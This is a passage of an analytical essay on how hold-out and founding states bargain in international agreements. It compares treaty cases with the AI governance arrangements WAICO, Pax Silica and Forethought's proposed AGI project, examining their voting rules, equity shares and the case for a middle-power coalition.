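| China and India, Montreal | Hardly | Little at first, then some trade | Yes | A fund for all developing countries |
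| China, WTO | Yes | Secure access to export markets | Yes, but only China needed a deal | Worse terms |
| Canada, AIIB | Yes | A say in the bank and its lending | Barely, since founders held almost all the shares | Fewer shares |
| India, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Some nuclear trade | Only if every nuclear-weapon state agreed | No change, and it still has not joined |

Size alone did not give a hold-out bargaining power. China had over a billion people during both the ozone and the trade talks, but the ozone treaty might have failed without it, while the WTO worked well enough. Countries outside Kyoto or the original ozone treaty still benefited when others cut their emissions, but a country outside the WTO had no guarantee that its exporters could sell abroad. WTO members knew that China lost more the longer it waited.

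The terms must also still be open to change when a hold-out bargains. The Kyoto Protocol's forest rules were unfinished in 2001, so negotiators could raise Russia's limit under them without amending the protocol. The ozone treaty's members could add a fund at one of their regular meetings. A hold-out has nothing to win when a date is written into the treaty and every privileged member must consent to changing it, as with the nuclear cut-off.

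The hold-out must also want to join eventually, or at least seem to. Russia and the two Asian countries asked for things that members could give, and signed when they got them. India told its delegates to ask for nothing on the nuclear treaty. Rich countries that stayed out of the seabed treaty until its 1994 rewrite met all of these conditions, but the United States still did not join.

These cases probably make waiting look like a better strategy than it is, because a government that waits for concessions and gets none rarely leaves a record of trying. Most states, like Mali in the seabed talks, would not have met the first condition.

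Treaty drafters can reduce a hold-out's leverage by setting a lower threshold for entry into force, but the treaty may then cover less. If Kyoto had needed only 40% of emissions instead of 55%, it could have taken effect without both the United States and Russia, and Russia would have had much less to bargain with. But the protocol would then have bound countries responsible for less than half of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions.

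## Founding membership in AI organisations and proposals

China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders receive no extra votes or reserved shares, so they get much less than the founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank did.

Premier Li Qiang suggested WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. It is meant to spread AI technology to countries that lack it, align national rules and technical standards, and address the risks of civilian AI. Magliveras, a professor of international law, has published a commentary on the agreement's main articles.

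| Subject | Rule | Difference between a founder and a later member |
|---|---|---|
| Joining (Article 10) | Open to every state, but the Council must approve applications | A founder needs only to ratify |
| Voting (Article 7) | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of members present and voting | None |
| Dues (Article 9) | Based on each state's payment class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency | None |
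| Chair (Article 6) | Elected by the Council, with regard to geographical balance | None |
| Leaving (Article 17) | At least a year's notice | None |

The founders' one legal privilege is that they can join without anyone's permission. India did not sign, while its rival Pakistan signed on the first day. If India had signed, it could have become a member by ratifying at any time. Now it would have to apply to a Council where Pakistan, once it ratifies, could prevent a consensus. Pakistan could delay India's entry this way but probably couldn't stop it, because if all the founders were members and voted, Pakistan would need 12 other states to vote against India as well.

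States could also become founders after the ceremony. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven others, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry said it would welcome more countries but did not say whether they would count as founders.

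Early members may even be worse off financially. Suppose WAICO's budget is $10 million a year and a small state owes one unit of dues. If the first few members owe 20 units between them, the state pays $500,000 a year. Once new members bring the total to 100 units, the state pays $100,000. WAICO can accept donations, so China may cover much of the early cost.

### The first three members

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a founder has no vote until it ratifies. Kenya signed on the first day, but if it ratifies in 2030, other states will have been making decisions without it for four years.

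Article 7 determines how few states could make those decisions. At least two-thirds of the members must attend, and if they can't reach a consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could be enough with 29 members, and a single vote with three members, but both figures are one too low. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes.

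| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Treaties usually don't count abstaining members as "present and voting", so one vote could be enough if two members attended and one abstained.

Two states have approved the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government then decided to accept it, in a document published on 18 November, and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more state should be enough to bring the agreement into force.

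China and Russia could then outvote the third member, or meet without it. They could set the scale of dues, write the financial regulations and decide which applicants to admit. Later members could change those rules, but with 38 members voting they would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block a change. The agreement's largest early-arrival advantage goes to the states that ratify first.

China may have little interest in using the advantage of joining early, because it wants a broad membership. Magliveras points out that decisions by two states would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. The first members could avoid this problem by delaying important decisions until, say, 20 states had ratified.

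Influence over the rules is also the main benefit that supporters of WAICO describe. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, told Xinhua that membership would let Uzbekistan help write international rules as well as adapt to them. He also praised China's plan to offer 5,000 AI training places, but China is offering them to developing countries in general, so a state may not need to join WAICO to receive them.

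### Pax Silica

The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its first declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India followed in February.

The declaration is a statement of principles that creates no votes or dues, so it gives founders no privilege comparable to those in a treaty. India was left out in December but signed the same text as Japan ten weeks later. Latecomers do need an American invitation, whereas WAICO's Council decides on new members by vote.

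The Gulf deals suggest that states did not have to sign the declaration to get access to chips. The Commerce Department authorised the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, before the declaration existed. Membership might still make later approvals easier. The group later issued the San Francisco Declaration, in November 2026, but reports differ on how many states signed it, so it is a poor guide to how fast the group is growing.

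China objects to such exclusive groups. When Li proposed WAICO, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

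WAICO is formally more open than Pax Silica, but its first round was also by invitation. Two days after the signing, Hárs (2026) noted in *WAICO emerges* that China had shown the text to the states it invited but had not yet published it. Other governments could not have studied the terms in time to sign on the first day.

### Forethought's AGI project

Founders would get far more under Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposal, which Forethought describes as work in progress, borrows from Intelsat. A group of mostly democratic countries would develop AGI together and agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Each party's voting power would depend on its share of ownership.

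| Equity | Who gets it | What it mostly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | United States | Having built early |
| 15% | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Intelligence ties with Washington, or a key place in the chip industry |
| 23% | Later members, companies and individuals, who buy it in stages | Having money to invest |
| 10% | All countries in "good standing" | Restraint |

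Forethought justifies the American majority by US dominance in AI and the likelihood that the United States would otherwise go ahead without partners. Founder status, however, has little to do with who signs first. France could sign on the first day and still be a later member, while Germany would be a founder because of its role in making chip equipment. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join. It also excludes China as a founder because it assumes that the United States would refuse.

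Founders would have to pay for their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would own 1.875% and owe $18.75 billion towards that run. For New Zealand, that is about 7% of annual economic output, so the founders would probably divide the 15% by size instead.

### What the founders could block

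A later member that bought 1.875% would receive the same profits as a founder with that share, and the same votes on ordinary decisions. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Founders would have more control over major decisions, such as when to release a model, because these would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. With nine founders, any four could block a major decision, and four of the smaller founders might own only 7.5% of the project between them.

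The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the second condition, which changes the balance of power considerably. If the two-thirds threshold is measured against all the equity, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach it. The other founders' 15% would be just enough, but the United States could also get those votes from later members. The eight smaller founders could not block anything on their own.

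If only voting shares are counted, they would have even less power. Companies that buy equity get no votes, and countries that stay outside the project apparently get none for their part of the reserved 10%. Before anyone else bought in, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting points, or 78%. It could pass major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11% of the equity. Until then, the founders' veto would be the only check on it in the voting rules.

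Founders would also have physical means of control that later members couldn't buy. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

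### The reward for restraint

A country would be in good standing if it didn't train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission and didn't attack members, including by hacking. It would get access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10%. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and the other half by population.

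If the project earned $1 trillion a year and 150 countries with a combined 6 billion people were in good standing, a country of 1 million people would get about $342 million a year, or $342 per person. China would get about $12 billion, or $8.60 per person.

Because the payment doesn't depend on how many chips a country has, no country has a reason to build more in order to be paid to stop. But this also makes the offer weak for the countries whose restraint matters most. China would give up an independent AI programme in return for 1.2% of the profits, while the small country would give up nothing, since it was never going to train a frontier model. For countries like China, the threat of losing AI-related trade would have to be the main reason to accept.

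Joining early wouldn't increase a country's share of the 10%, although the country would collect more annual payments. Each new member would reduce the others' shares.

Forethought wants the terms to be temporary, like Intelsat's. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members could catch up while they waited, but members of the AGI project would promise not to train rival models, so they would have less to bargain with when talks began. Changing the treaty would count as a major decision, which the United States could block. The smaller founders would therefore have to get the protections they want before they join.

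### Should middle powers form a group first?

Forethought suggests that a few democratic countries form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, because together they would have more bargaining power. A blueprint from researchers at Oxford goes further towards independence by proposing that middle powers pool their resources to develop advanced AI. In both proposals, the middle powers would act together before dealing with the countries leading in AI.

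Whether a coalition helps depends on what its members contribute. Suppose cooperation between the United States and three other countries would create an extra $240 billion, split equally among the parties whose agreement is essential.

| What the three countries offer | Each gets by bargaining alone | Each gets as one group |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, such as money, and one of them is enough | Almost nothing | $40 billion |
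| Three different things that are all essential | $60 billion | $40 billion |

In the first case, the United States can play the countries off against one another. If they form a group, the countries become one essential party and share half the gain. In the second case, each country is already essential, so bargaining separately splits the gain four ways. Forming a group turns the three essential countries into one party and costs each country $20 billion.

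The Netherlands, with ASML, is closer to the second case. Canada and New Zealand are closer to the first and would gain more from a coalition. But the equal split does not account for threats. The United States could pressure the Netherlands alone, as it has over exports to China, but would find it harder to pressure several allies at once.

A coalition has reason to form early because its bargaining power can disappear. Forethought lists threats that a coalition could make, such as refusing to supply chip-making equipment, closing its markets to American AI products or building a rival project. These would be much less effective after the United States had bought the machines and built AGI. Forethought admits that many of the threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close. It also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible,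 since the coalition would be asking for little and the United States would keep control of most decisions.

A coalition has the same membership problem as any other agreement, because each country can wait for the others to take the risk of confronting Washington, or make its own deal. Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, half of the smaller founders in Forethought's proposal, had signed the Pax Silica declaration by the end of 2025. They could still form a coalition, but they would be threatening to withhold goods from a partner they have promised to help supply.

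Middle powers have another reason to organise early, because the leading countries might make a deal without them. In the MIRI draft, for example, the United States and China would control entry to the Executive Council. Countries that could jointly withhold chips or machines might be able to insist on seats before the treaty was signed.

### Whether the founder's title brought states in

WAICO's signing dates are the best evidence so far. Twenty-nine states signed on the first day, eight more within about two weeks, and apparently only one more by early November. Seven states signed on the last day of July, which may reflect a rush to meet a deadline or the group meeting that China's Foreign Ministry had arranged that day for five of them. The ministry gave no cut-off date in its statements on the signings.

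In the condition for joining described earlier, F is the extra value of founder's terms. For WAICO, F is close to zero, so a state's decision should depend on what membership is worth and what it could gain by waiting. Membership costs little, and a state can leave with a year's notice. A state also has little to gain by waiting, because the agreement needs only three ratifications and no state can threaten to block it by holding out. Most states friendly to China would therefore have had reason to sign even without the title of founder.

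Existing ties to China explain many of the signatures. Hárs points to Chinese investment in Serbia and Chinese loans for large projects in Ethiopia and Kenya. But only 10 of Africa's 55 states signed on the first day, and three more followed that month. Many of the others also owe China money, so neither debt nor the title of founder was enough to get most African states to sign by then.

WAICO drew none of the rich Western countries that joined the AIIB in 2015. The bank offered them shares and a say in its lending, while WAICO offered them a forum for sharing technology that they mostly already had. Their relations with China had also worsened by 2026, so the comparison can't show that better founder's terms would have attracted them.

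Estimates of the founders' combined size differ. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or 40% of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

Most states have not yet had to choose between rival groups. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in 2024, and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Serbia and Senegal belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But none of Pax Silica's seven original signatories is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

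Countries can easily belong to both sides while the groups require so little of their members. This would become harder if one group controlled access to chips or banned its members from training large models. Even then, most WAICO members could remain in good standing with a project like Forethought's, because they have no frontier models to give up. China would have to choose between good standing and its own AI programme.
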